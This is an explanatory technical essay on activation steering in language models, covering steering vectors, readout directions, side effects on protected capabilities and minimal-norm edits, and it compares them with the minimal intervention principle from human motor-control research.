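# Which internal dimensions activation steering should leave uncorrected

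## What activation steering changes, and what it should not change

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers inside it while it produces text, without changing its weights. Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less can compute a single vector and add it to the model's internal state as it runs. But the same edit often has unintended effects. The answers may become less fluent, or the model may get worse at arithmetic. Whether anyone can predict such damage depends on what the edit does to the parts of the internal state unrelated to its purpose.

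### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current models, an embedding step first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer changes it. At the end an unembedding step turns the list at the last token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

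p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary. The model picks its next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

Much of the steering literature describes layers in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, and the multilayer perceptron, a small network, works on each position separately. Each part takes a linear projection of the list it receives ("reading"), computes something, and adds the result back to the list ("writing") rather than overwriting it. After twenty layers, the list at a position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything those layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this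 sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since the layers have no other way to pass results to one another. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

An activation is the vector h in the residual stream at one layer for one token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, lists 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers for Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and 3,584 dimensions and 28 layers for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. These are small models, and activations in large ones can have tens of thousands of dimensions. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a text of a thousand tokens produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

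In this subject, "dimension" usually means a direction, which may mix all of the 4,096 entries, rather than a single entry. The architecture gives no reason to expect each entry to have its own meaning, with entry 17 standing for politeness, say. Setting aside some normalisation steps, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same outputs.

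The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Each layer's multilayer perceptron typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Unrelated pieces of information therefore have to share overlapping directions, and steering along one direction can easily disturb something else.

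### Building a steering direction

The simplest edit adds a vector to the activation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed such vectors from a pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A vector from a single pair is quite noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs, and this difference of means is now a standard way to construct steering vectors.

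Take sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions, each with one sycophantic answer and one that is not. The experimenter writes out each question twice, ending once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the other letter, runs both versions through the model, and records the activation at the letter. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering direction:

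v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Because the two versions share the same question, most of what the activations carry about the question itself cancels. During use, the experimenter adds the direction back with a coefficient α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive coefficient α steers the model toward the behaviour, and a negative one steers it away. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for the model's opinion. With α = 2 at layer 13, Llama 2 7B replies that this is a great idea. With α = −2, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

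The recipe does not specify where to edit or how large the edit should be. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) edits every layer, but only at the final position. The coefficient alone is a poor guide to the size of an edit, because typical activations are longer at some layers than at others. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer.

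Anything that differs consistently between the two sets of examples survives the averaging and stays in v, whether or not it belongs to the behaviour. These remaining differences matter more for side effects than the ones that cancel. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer in tone, v points partly toward warmth. If the sycophantic answer is usually "A", v contains some of whatever distinguishes "A" from "B". *VIAS* (2026), which concerns steering toward several values at once, notes that different values can produce similar steering vectors, and that reweighting vectors along a single axis cannot create a new direction.

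### Reading an activation and following an edit forward

A steering direction describes what goes into the activation. To know what the edit changes, one also needs to know what comes out, and for this the useful object is a readout direction: the direction at the edited layer whose component a later computation or a probe responds to. (A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some concept.) The component is a dot product, the sum of the entrywise products of two vectors:

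β = r · h

Skifstad and colleagues use such a number as the strength of a feature, and they take r to be the difference of means, scaled to length one. Using the same vector for reading and writing is convenient but not necessary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how earlier theoretical work tied probing to the space of output words and steering to the space of input contexts, then connected the two through a specially chosen inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Under the ordinary inner product, the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best direction for inducing it.

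The effect of an edit is easy to compute with dot products. Adding αv to h moves the readout along r by α(r · v). It also moves the readout along any other direction s by α(s · v), which is zero only when v and s are at right angles. This explains much of the side-effect problem. If the model relies on s for arithmetic, an edit aimed at sycophancy will disturb arithmetic to the extent that v overlaps with s.

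Not every feature corresponds to a direction. Lee and colleagues collect exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A single dot product cannot distinguish seven points on a circle the way it distinguishes degrees of sycophancy.

Many of the computations that matter also sit several layers after the edit. The Jacobian connects the two places. Let g(h) be the activation at a later layer, viewed as a function of the activation h at the edited layer. For a small edit δ,

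g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + Jδ, where J = ∂g/∂h

The entry of J in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the later activation changes with entry j of the earlier one. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has nearly 17 million entries. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the Jacobian across all of them. *Activation Flow* (2026) extends this calculation to the logits.

Exchanging the Jacobian's rows and columns gives Jᵀ, which maps readout directions in a later layer back to the edited layer. If a later computation responds to direction r in its own layer, its response to the edit δ is r · (Jδ), which equals (Jᵀr) · δ, so Jᵀr is that computation's readout direction at the edited layer. In principle, an experimenter can map all downstream readout directions back this way and compare them with the proposed edit.

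The Jacobian depends on h, so it varies with the prompt and the token, and a direction that matters in one sentence may matter less in another. It is also a first-order approximation, which can be inaccurate for a large edit. *Activation Flow* deals with this by recomputing the Jacobian at each point as the activation moves. An edit at one token can also affect later tokens through attention, and a Jacobian that covers only one position doesn't capture this effect.

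At the far end of the model, the natural thing to compare is the pair of next-token distributions with and without the edit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the unsteered distribution and q is the steered one. The divergence is zero when they give every token the same probability, and it grows as they become more different. Suppose the unsteered model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the steered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.51, using natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives about 0.37, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

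Experimenters can use KL divergence without deciding beforehand which abilities to test. They can compute it on text unrelated to the target, where an ideal edit would change nothing. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. For example, swapping "big" for "large" throughout a document can produce a higher total than changing one digit in a calculation.

### Targets, protected capabilities and side effects

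The target behaviour is the behaviour the experimenter means to change, such as sycophancy in the example above. A protected capability is an ability or behaviour the experimenter means to leave unchanged. A side effect is a change in anything other than the target behaviour.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) calls the steered behaviour the "source" and each measured behaviour a "target", so its side effects are changes in targets. The underlying idea is the same. In one example, a model becomes more concise under steering and, as a result, also appears less expert. Here, we would call concision the target behaviour and the loss of apparent expertise a side effect.

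Measuring a side effect of steering requires a baseline, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and takes the difference. It does this for language quality, for task capabilities such as knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and for safety and reliability, which includes social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A side effect can also be an improvement, as when a model steered for another purpose becomes more truthful.

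Constraints on steering protect only the capabilities that someone chooses to include. Raj protects three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school science and commonsense reasoning, and accepts a coefficient only if the estimated loss on each, with an allowance for statistical error, stays within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Grade-school mathematics problems and the prediction of ordinary text are checked only afterward. An edit could therefore satisfy every constraint and still damage other capabilities.

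Some effects of steering are hard to classify. A concise answer contains less explanation than a long one, and the missing explanation could be a side effect or part of being concise. The experimenter has to decide which before measuring anything, because the definition of the target determines what counts as a side effect.

### What decides the remaining dimensions

Suppose an experimenter wants to edit a 4,096-dimensional activation h so that the target readout r · h rises by exactly 2. This gives one equation in 4,096 unknowns, so the possible edits form a 4,095-dimensional family. In a three-dimensional toy model with r = (1, 0, 0), the edits (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 0) both raise the readout by 2, but the second also moves the activation 5 units along a dimension that doesn't affect the readout. Fixing three or four readouts instead of one would still leave more than 4,000 dimensions of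 the edit undetermined in the full model.

Every steering method selects one edit from this family, explicitly or implicitly. With a difference of means, the selection depends largely on accidental features of the example set. A minimal-norm edit uses the vector with the smallest Euclidean length that produces the required change. Neither method accounts for the protected capabilities. Steering still lacks a principled way to determine which of the remaining dimensions an edit can safely ignore and which it must account for.

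Movement scientists have faced the same kind of problem for decades, because a motor task has infinitely many solutions. *Embodied sensorimotor control* illustrates this with reaching for a cup of coffee. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), Todorov and Jordan proposed that an optimal feedback controller corrects a deviation only when it interferes with the task, so the task determines which dimensions the controller leaves alone.

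## Why good motor controllers leave some errors uncorrected

Someone who reaches for the same cup twenty times will usually grasp it every time, but the shoulder, elbow and wrist move slightly differently on each reach. Todorov and Jordan point out that individual joints and muscles vary more from trial to trial than the quantities that determine success, such as the final position of the fingertip. Similarly, when an experimenter pushes a limb off course, the person's correction restores the outcome of the task rather than the original path.

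Both facts are hard to reconcile with the older view, in which the brain first plans one trajectory and then tracks it. A tracking mechanism receives only the trajectory, without information about which details matter for the goal, so it would suppress every deviation alike. Todorov and Jordan replaced the two stages with optimal feedback control. At each moment, an optimal feedback controller uses the best available estimate of the body's state to choose the command that minimises the expected cost of the rest of the task, without following a planned path.

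### Cost-to-go and redundancy

At the end of a reach, all arm postures that put the fingertip on the target are equally good, so redundancy can be defined geometrically. This does not work halfway through the reach, because the fingertip does not have to be anywhere in particular yet. Todorov and Jordan therefore define redundancy by the future cost of the movement.

Let x be the state of the body, including positions, velocities and muscle activity, and let u be the vector of motor commands. Each instant has a cost ℓ, which can include both error and effort. The cost-to-go is the total cost still to be expected from a given state if control is optimal from there on:

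v*(t, x) = min E[ ∫ ℓ(s, x(s), u(s)) ds ]

The integral runs from the present time t to the end of the movement, E averages over noise, and the minimum is over all feedback laws. Now let x̄ be the average state at time t and Δx the deviation from it on one particular trial. The deviation is redundant when it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged:

Δv* = v*(t, x̄ + Δx) − v*(t, x̄) = 0

This agrees with the geometric definition at the end of the movement but can differ from it earlier. For example, if a raised elbow leaves the hand exactly where it should be but makes the last part of the reach harder to brake, the deviation is not redundant.

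### Deriving the minimal intervention principle

For their derivation, Todorov and Jordan model how commands move the body. They assume that the state x drifts by itself at a rate a(x), that a command u pushes it at a rate B(x)u, and that each noise source k adds a random push proportional to C_k u. This noise is multiplicative, meaning that it grows with the command, as noise in real muscles does. The cost has a task term q(x) and an effort term ½uᵀRu.

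Write ∇v for the gradient of v*, and H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Over a short interval, a command affects the expected total cost in three ways. It costs effort. It moves the state to a place with a higher or lower cost-to-go. And it adds noise, which raises the expected cost wherever the cost-to-go curves upward. The sum of these is

uᵀBᵀ∇v + ½uᵀZu, where Z = R + Σ C_kᵀ H C_k

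Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the optimal control law:

u* = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇v

The factor Bᵀ∇v measures how fast each command would change the cost-to-go, and Z is the penalty for issuing commands. Z includes both reasons Todorov and Jordan give for a controller to hold back. The matrix R is the effort penalty, and the sum over k represents the extra noise that a larger command brings. If both were zero, the theory would allow a controller to correct redundant deviations, which would be pointless but harmless.

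What happens after a deviation Δx? Near x̄ the gradient changes by about HΔx. If everything else stays roughly constant, the command changes by −Z⁻¹BᵀHΔx. The clearest case is one where the average state already sits at the lowest point of the cost-to-go, so that ∇v is zero there. Then

Δv* ≈ ½ΔxᵀHΔx

and the push from the controller is −BZ⁻¹BᵀHΔx. Both expressions contain HΔx. At a minimum the curvature is never negative, so Δv* is zero exactly when HΔx is zero, and then the push is zero too. To this order of approximation, the controller leaves a redundant deviation uncorrected.

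Todorov and Jordan treat the general case, in which the gradient on the average trajectory need not vanish. They measure correction as the part of the controller's push that opposes Δx, and find that correction and added cost are both dot products of Δx with the vector ∇v + HΔx. The dot product for correction is weighted by BZ⁻¹Bᵀ, a positive semi-definite matrix. Such a matrix never turns a vector by more than a right angle, so the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. (Their expansion of Δv* omits the usual factor of ½ on the curvature term, so the match is looser than the formulas suggest when the gradient is not zero.) The same relation implies that the optimal controller amplifies a random fluctuation that carries the body to a lower-cost state.

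Since this analysis covers only small deviations, Todorov and Jordan also solved 100 randomly generated control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Correction and added cost were positively correlated at every time step. The state varied less in directions where the task cost was higher.

### Two effectors that must sum to zero

A one-step example shows the principle in numbers. Two effectors have positions x₁ and x₂, and the task requires them to sum to zero. The controller sees the deviation, issues the commands u₁ and u₂, and pays

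(x₁ + u₁ + x₂ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²

The first term is the task cost (x₁ + x₂)², evaluated after the correction, and the rest is effort. Setting both derivatives to zero gives u₁ = u₂ = −(x₁ + x₂)/3, and the cost-to-go before the correction is (x₁ + x₂)²/3. This cost does not change along the direction (1, −1), so that direction is redundant.

If the deviation is (3, −3), the sum is already zero, so the controller does nothing. If the deviation is (3, 1), the commands are (−4/3, −4/3). This deviation splits into a relevant part (2, 2) and a redundant part (1, −1). The controller shrinks the relevant part to (2/3, 2/3) and leaves the redundant part unchanged. It doesn't remove the relevant part completely, because correcting the last third would add more in effort than it saved in error.

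For comparison, a second controller with the same weights on error and effort pulls each effector to zero separately. It minimises (x₁ + u₁)² + (x₂ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂², so it halves each deviation.

| Deviation | Controller | Commands | Sum afterwards | Effort | Error plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | Task only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | Each to zero | (−3/2, 3/2) | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
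| (3, 1) | Task only | (−4/3, −4/3) | 4/3 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| (3, 1) | Each to zero | (−3/2, −1/2) | 2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

For (3, −3), the second controller uses 4.5 units of effort without improving the sum, which was already exactly right. With multiplicative noise, the correction would make the sum less accurate. If each command had a random error with a standard deviation of 20% of its size, the sum would typically be off by about 0.4 after the correction.

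Over many steps, this policy produces the pattern that movement scientists see. If a new random disturbance of variance 1 hits each effector at every step, and the first controller responds each time, then after ten steps the variance along (1, −1) has grown to 10, while the variance along (1, 1) has settled at about 1.1.

Todorov and Jordan simulated a more physical version, with two masses on a line, noisy actuators and feedback that arrived 50 milliseconds late. In one task, the midpoint of the masses had to stop at zero. In the other, the masses started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at any shared position. The final positions spread out along whichever direction the task left free, so changing the task changed the direction of the spread.

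### Why tracking a trajectory costs more

The second controller in the example is a simple trajectory tracker, because it has a desired value for each effector even though the task needs only their sum. Todorov and Jordan show that trajectory trackers in general share this disadvantage. Tracking amounts to adding terms to the objective that penalise departures from the chosen path.

Their proof is geometric and covers any number of cost terms, but the case of two terms takes only a few lines. Let T be the expected cost of the real task, including effort, and S the expected squared distance from the desired trajectory. A controller minimises T + λS. Raise the weight on tracking from λ₁ to λ₂, and call the resulting costs T₁, S₁ and T₂, S₂. Each controller is the best one for its own weight, so

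T₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁S₂ and T₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding the two inequalities gives S₂ ≤ S₁, and substituting this into the first gives T₁ ≤ T₂. Putting more weight on the trajectory can therefore never improve performance on the task, and will normally worsen it.

This holds even if the desired trajectory is excellent. However, the argument compares only how good the movements are, and ignores how hard it is to find the controller. Tracking is relatively simple to compute, which is why engineers often use it. Guigon (2021), in *A computational theory for the production of limb movements*, objects that Todorov and Jordan's theory needs a new controller for every task, and even for each arrangement of intermediate targets. Guigon proposes a single general-purpose controller that receives goals as constraints. He argues that this controller would still show minimal intervention, which requires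 only multiplicative noise and a good estimate of the body's state, and that it doesn't have to take the statistics of the noise into account.

### The uncontrolled manifold

To test whether people behave like the first controller, researchers must measure which deviations people leave uncorrected. The most common method starts from the uncontrolled manifold, the set of all body configurations that give the same value of the task variable. The task Jacobian J maps small changes in the body variables to changes in the task variable. For small deviations, the manifold is nearly flat and consists of the directions that J maps to zero. In the example, J is (1, 1), and the uncontrolled manifold is the line along (1, −1).

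Real tasks can have far more dimensions of movement that don't affect the result. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used 20 finger joints to move a cursor in two dimensions, so 18 dimensions of finger movement had no effect on the cursor.

The analysis splits each trial's deviation from the mean into a part f_UCM inside the manifold and a part f_ORT at right angles to it, and then computes the variance per dimension. With n body variables, d task variables and N trials,

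V_UCM = Σ|f_UCM|² / ((n − d)N) and V_ORT = Σ|f_ORT|² / (dN)

A ratio V_UCM / V_ORT above 1 is the usual sign that the nervous system stabilises the task variable and lets the rest vary. In the ten-step example the ratio is about 9.

*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (2010) examines a serious weakness of the ratio, which is that its value depends on the choice of coordinates. If two effectors vary independently, each with a variance of 1 square centimetre, and nothing corrects their errors, the ratio for their sum is exactly 1. If the second effector is recorded in millimetres instead, its variance becomes 100, the task Jacobian becomes (1, 0.1), and the same data give a ratio of about 50. Nobody would mix units like this on purpose, but researchers studying an arm face a similar choice between measuring a joint angle from the neighbouring limb segment and measuring it from the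 vertical. The uncontrolled manifold is the same set of postures in any coordinates, and so is the set of deviations with Δv* = 0, but the choice of coordinates changes which directions are at right angles and which amounts of variance are equal.

Even in sensible coordinates, a high ratio doesn't establish that feedback is selective. *Same geometry, different dynamics* (2026) criticises the method for what it misses about control. One omission is clear from the formulas, which add up squared deviations without regard to their order. At least two other mechanisms can produce the same elongated variance. In *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (2020), simulated arms that point to a line show it without sensory feedback, because opposing muscles contract together and stiffen the arm in advance. Akulin, Carlier and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Control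 of Redundant (Abundant) Systems as Algorithms Stabilizing Subspaces*, use feedback but no cost function. Their rule adjusts the body variables only in response to errors in the task variables, so it doesn't respond to deviations inside the manifold.

### What people correct when the task changes

A better test is to disturb a movement and watch the response while changing only the task. *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (Diedrichsen, 2007) reports such a test, using a physical setup that nearly matches the two-effector example. Ten participants held a robotic handle in each hand and made 10-centimetre reaches. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved a single cursor, shown at their average position, to a single target. On half of the trials, the robot pushed one hand sideways.

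With two cursors, an optimal controller treats the hands independently, so only the pushed hand should correct. With one cursor, only the hands' average position matters, and both hands should correct because two half-sized commands take less effort than one full-sized command. The participants behaved as predicted. The unpushed hand showed no significant change with two cursors, but with one cursor it began to correct 190 milliseconds after the start of the movement. It did so even when the cursor was invisible, so the participants' understanding of the task was enough to change their reactions.

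On trials without a push, the hands' own noise produced, as expected, a stronger negative correlation between their endpoints with one cursor (−0.81) than with two (−0.22). Without visual feedback, the correlations were −0.44 and −0.18. A strong negative correlation means that errors in which the hands deviated in opposite directions, like (3, −3), had accumulated.

This is strong evidence for two reasons. Diedrichsen fitted the model to unperturbed movements and to the pushed hand in the two-cursor task, so the model predicted the other hand's response without being fitted to it. Stiffening the muscles in advance also cannot explain that response, because stiffness in one arm does not make that arm move when something pushes the other. In a related two-handed task, White and Diedrichsen (2013), in *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms Allows for Learning*, found that people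 can even change policies from one movement to the next in response to a visual cue.

The hands are not perfectly independent, however. In *Parallel Specification of Visuomotor Feedback Gains during Bimanual Reaching to Independent Goals*, people reached for a wide or narrow target with each hand. They corrected less when reaching for a wide target, as they should. But they corrected more strongly toward a wide target when the other hand had a narrow one, even though the other hand's target had no bearing on success.

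Liu and Todorov (2007), in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, tested redundancy within a single hand. In their third experiment, ten people reached around an obstacle to touch a target that a robot was slowly lowering. The target had vertical stripes, and people were told to hit it as close to the centre stripe as possible, so height hardly mattered. Their vertical errors were significantly more variable than their sideways errors, whereas the two had been equal in the previous experiment, which used a bull's-eye. People also failed to follow the target all the way down, since the height of their endpoints varied less relative to the room than relative to the target. They were able to adjust to a moving target, because they corrected, though not completely, when it jumped 9 centimetres sideways. However, the analysis excluded failed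 trials, which left 58% of the data in this experiment.

In the first two experiments, people left part of an error uncorrected even though it mattered to the task. Seven participants made 30-centimetre reaches to a target that sometimes jumped 5 centimetres to the side. When it jumped 300 milliseconds into the reach, they stopped short of its new position. The correction lasted about 400 milliseconds, and a separate movement of that size takes a little under 300, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. In Liu and Todorov's model, the optimal controller becomes less sensitive to position near the end of a reach because a strong last-minute correction would interfere with stopping. They then let eight people strike a solid target instead of touching it gently, and late corrections became more complete, as the model predicted. A good controller may therefore leave a relevant error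 uncorrected when correcting it would interfere with another part of the task.

This makes the cost function hard to determine from behaviour alone. Liu and Todorov had no independent estimate of the weight on effort and chose it to fit the data. Guigon counts such weights among the theory's main limitations because it is unclear how to measure the rate at which a person trades energy for accuracy.

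*Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control* (Doyen, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur, 2025) examines how quickly people can stop correcting an error that has become irrelevant. Twenty people reached for either a square 2.5 centimetres wide or a bar 30 centimetres wide. The variance of the endpoints was 0.127 for the square and 1.704 for the bar, rising to 0.146 and 5.653 when a robot pushed the hand to the right. On some trials the square turned into a bar during the reach, and the muscles' response to the push was then weaker from about 100 milliseconds after the push began.

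Another 20 people did the same task in a force field that pushed the hand sideways in proportion to its forward speed, so they also had to adapt to new dynamics. When the target was a bar from the start, they used its width as freely as the first group did. When it became a bar during the reach, they ended closer to its centre than the first group did, correcting errors that no longer mattered. Leaving an error alone thus depends on an up-to-date control policy, and people update that policy less well while learning something else.

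### Muscles and habits

The evidence from muscles is more mixed. *Structured variability of muscle activations supports the minimal intervention principle* (Valero-Cuevas, Venkadesan and Todorov, 2009) reports the first direct physiological evidence at the muscle level that people preferentially control task-relevant parameters. It also reports non-negligible variance in all seven dimensions of muscle activation. This counts against the idea that the nervous system simplifies control by using only a few fixed combinations of muscles, which would keep activity within a few dimensions.

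de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, changed what a muscle does and looked for signs of re-optimisation. They recorded the electrical activity of five wrist muscles and used it to drive a cursor, with a computer model translating activity into force. Then they "cut" one muscle virtually by setting its force in the model to zero. Its activity no longer had any effect on the task but still cost effort, so an optimal controller would reduce it and eventually stop using the muscle. Instead, in six participants, its activity rose to 2.87 times the earlier level, and it had not come down after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. The participants had scaled up their usual pattern for the whole wrist. They also kept using a muscle whose output the experimenters had made unusually noisy, and a muscle that the experimenters had actually damaged.

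In *Learning to Use Muscles*, Loeb (2021) attributes such findings to trial-and-error learning, in which people acquire motor programs that are good enough, then recall them and interpolate between them. This does not directly contradict Diedrichsen's results, because his participants switched between two tasks that used their ordinary bodies, whereas de Rugy and colleagues gave people a wrist that worked in a new way. A learned repertoire could contain near-optimal responses to familiar situations and still fail to produce new ones within an afternoon. If so, the minimal intervention principle describes the result of long practice, and we cannot assume that the nervous system recalculates which dimensions are redundant whenever the body changes.

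### Redundant activity in the motor cortex

In muscle experiments, researchers have to estimate how muscle activity turns into movement. A brain-computer interface removes this uncertainty, because the experimenter defines the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) used one to study redundancy in the brain. Three rhesus monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of 85 to 94 neural units in the primary motor cortex. The researchers summarised this activity in ten dimensions, of which two controlled the cursor's velocity and the other eight had no effect on it.

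In each session the monkeys first used one mapping from activity to cursor movement and then learned a second one. Hennig and colleagues used six accounts of how the brain might choose its redundant activity to predict the distribution in the eight free dimensions under the second mapping. They scored each account's predictions on a scale from 0% error (a perfect match with the observed histograms) to 100% (a complete mismatch). Because the data were limited, the lowest achievable error was about 7%.

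| Account | Predicted activity in the eight free dimensions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | The pattern with the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Any physiologically possible value, all equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | The pattern closest to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Drawn from everything seen under the first mapping, whatever the current movement | 23.8% |
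| Persistent strategy | The old pattern for the same movement, corrected only in the two dimensions that matter | 17.4% |
| Fixed distribution | Whatever accompanied the same activity in those two dimensions under the first mapping | 13.4% |

The two minimal accounts are based on economy of effort, and one of them, minimal deviation, is the neural counterpart of a minimal-norm edit. The two uncontrolled accounts and the persistent strategy are based on minimal intervention, because under them the brain can adjust the two relevant dimensions independently of the other eight. Under the fixed-distribution account, which had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions, the brain cannot make these adjustments independently.

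The lead over the persistent strategy is only four percentage points, but a second test distinguishes the ideas more clearly. Some dimensions controlled the cursor under the first mapping but had no effect on it under the second. The variance in these dimensions fell slightly after the switch, whereas it should have grown if the brain stops correcting activity that no longer matters. Activity in the free dimensions, which did not affect the cursor, remained tied to activity in the controlled ones, even though the two sets were at right angles.

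These results cover only one to two hours of practice with each new mapping, and Hennig and colleagues think the constraints may loosen over days or weeks. The results also do not rule out optimal feedback control, because the test treats activity in the motor cortex as the control signal. If the control signal is instead the input to the motor cortex from other areas, then the cortex is part of the system being controlled, and its wiring could couple dimensions that are separate in the readout.

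## What a minimal-norm edit keeps fixed

An experimenter can keep a language model's redundant activity as close as possible to a baseline by always using a minimal-norm edit. The monkeys in Hennig and colleagues' study did not keep their redundant neural activity as close to a baseline as they could have.

### The shortest edit to one readout

Let v be the target's readout direction, scaled to length one. The experimenter wants the readout v · h of an activation h to reach a set value β*, and looks for the shortest edit u that achieves this:

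minimise |u| subject to v · (h + u) = β*

Skifstad and colleagues, who use the result to set targets for a feedback controller, prove that there is exactly one answer and that it lies along v:

u = (β* − v · h)v

The proof splits any candidate edit into a part along v and a part perpendicular to v. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the readout, so the edit still meets the condition without it. By Pythagoras' theorem, removing that part makes the edit shorter unless it was already zero. The shortest edit is therefore a multiple of v, and only one multiple gives the required readout.

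For any direction s at right angles to v, s · u is zero, so the activation's component along s does not change. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this holds for 4,095 of them. This resembles minimal intervention, but Todorov and Jordan's controller leaves a dimension uncorrected because deviations in it do not affect the cost-to-go, while the minimal-norm edit does so because moving along that dimension would make the edit longer, whether or not anything depends on it.

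The theorem also takes the readout direction v as given. If the computation behind the target behaviour responds to a different direction, at an angle φ to v, then an edit along v must be 1/cos φ times as long as the shortest edit. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the strength of the edit at each layer so that a probe's probability reaches about 0.9999, and reports near-perfect control of the probe. Because even perfect control of a readout doesn't guarantee good text, the paper evaluates the generated text separately.

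### When a protected readout overlaps the target

Suppose a protected capability depends on another unit-length readout direction, w. An edit of c units along v changes that readout by c(w · v), which is c times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps, noting that other features can affect their measure of feature strength, and find the approximation good enough for steering. That finding doesn't establish whether the approximation is good enough for the protected capability.

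Take a cosine of 0.6 and a required change of 2. We can choose coordinates in which v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The minimal-norm edit is (2, 0), which moves the protected readout by 1.2. To leave w unmoved, the edit needs a second component y such that 0.6 × 2 + 0.8y = 0, so y = −1.5. The edit (2, −1.5) has length 2.5. In general, the shortest edit that changes the target by c and leaves w unmoved is

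u = c(v − (v · w)w) / (1 − (v · w)²)

and its length is c/√(1 − (v · w)²).

| Cosine between v and w | Movement of w under the shortest edit | Length of the shortest edit that leaves w unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2 | No such edit exists |

Complete protection makes the edit only 25% longer at a cosine of 0.6, but more than three times as long at 0.95. At a cosine of 1, the two readouts are the same number, so no edit can change one without changing the other.

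The shortest edit therefore need not be the least harmful. The longer edit isn't automatically better either, because its sideways movement of 1.5 could disturb a third computation that the shortest edit would have left alone. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each movement matters, and Euclidean length contains no information about this. (Other measures of size are possible. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), for instance, looks for the edit that best preserves the model's distribution over off-target concepts.)

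Related concepts tend to have related directions, so protecting their readouts can lengthen the edit more than protecting random directions would. In 4,096 dimensions, 1,024 random directions together contain on average a quarter of the squared length of v, so protecting all of them would lengthen the edit from 2 to only about 2.3. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports an experiment that steered models with the vectors of mathematical concepts, on texts about narrower concepts, and measured the readouts of 136 concepts in the resulting text. The steered concept moved more than the others on average, but its median rank was only 17th to 48th.

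### Edits with similar formulas

Several common edits resemble the minimal-norm edit but impose different conditions. The table shows each one applied to the activation (3, 4), where the first coordinate is the target readout.

| Edit | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-norm edit to 4 | This activation's readout is 4 | (4, 4) |
| Adding the fixed vector (2, 0) | Every readout rises by 2 | (5, 4) |
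| Projecting the direction out | This activation's readout is 0 | (0, 4) |
| Least-squares concept erasure | No linear classifier can detect the concept | (2, 4) |
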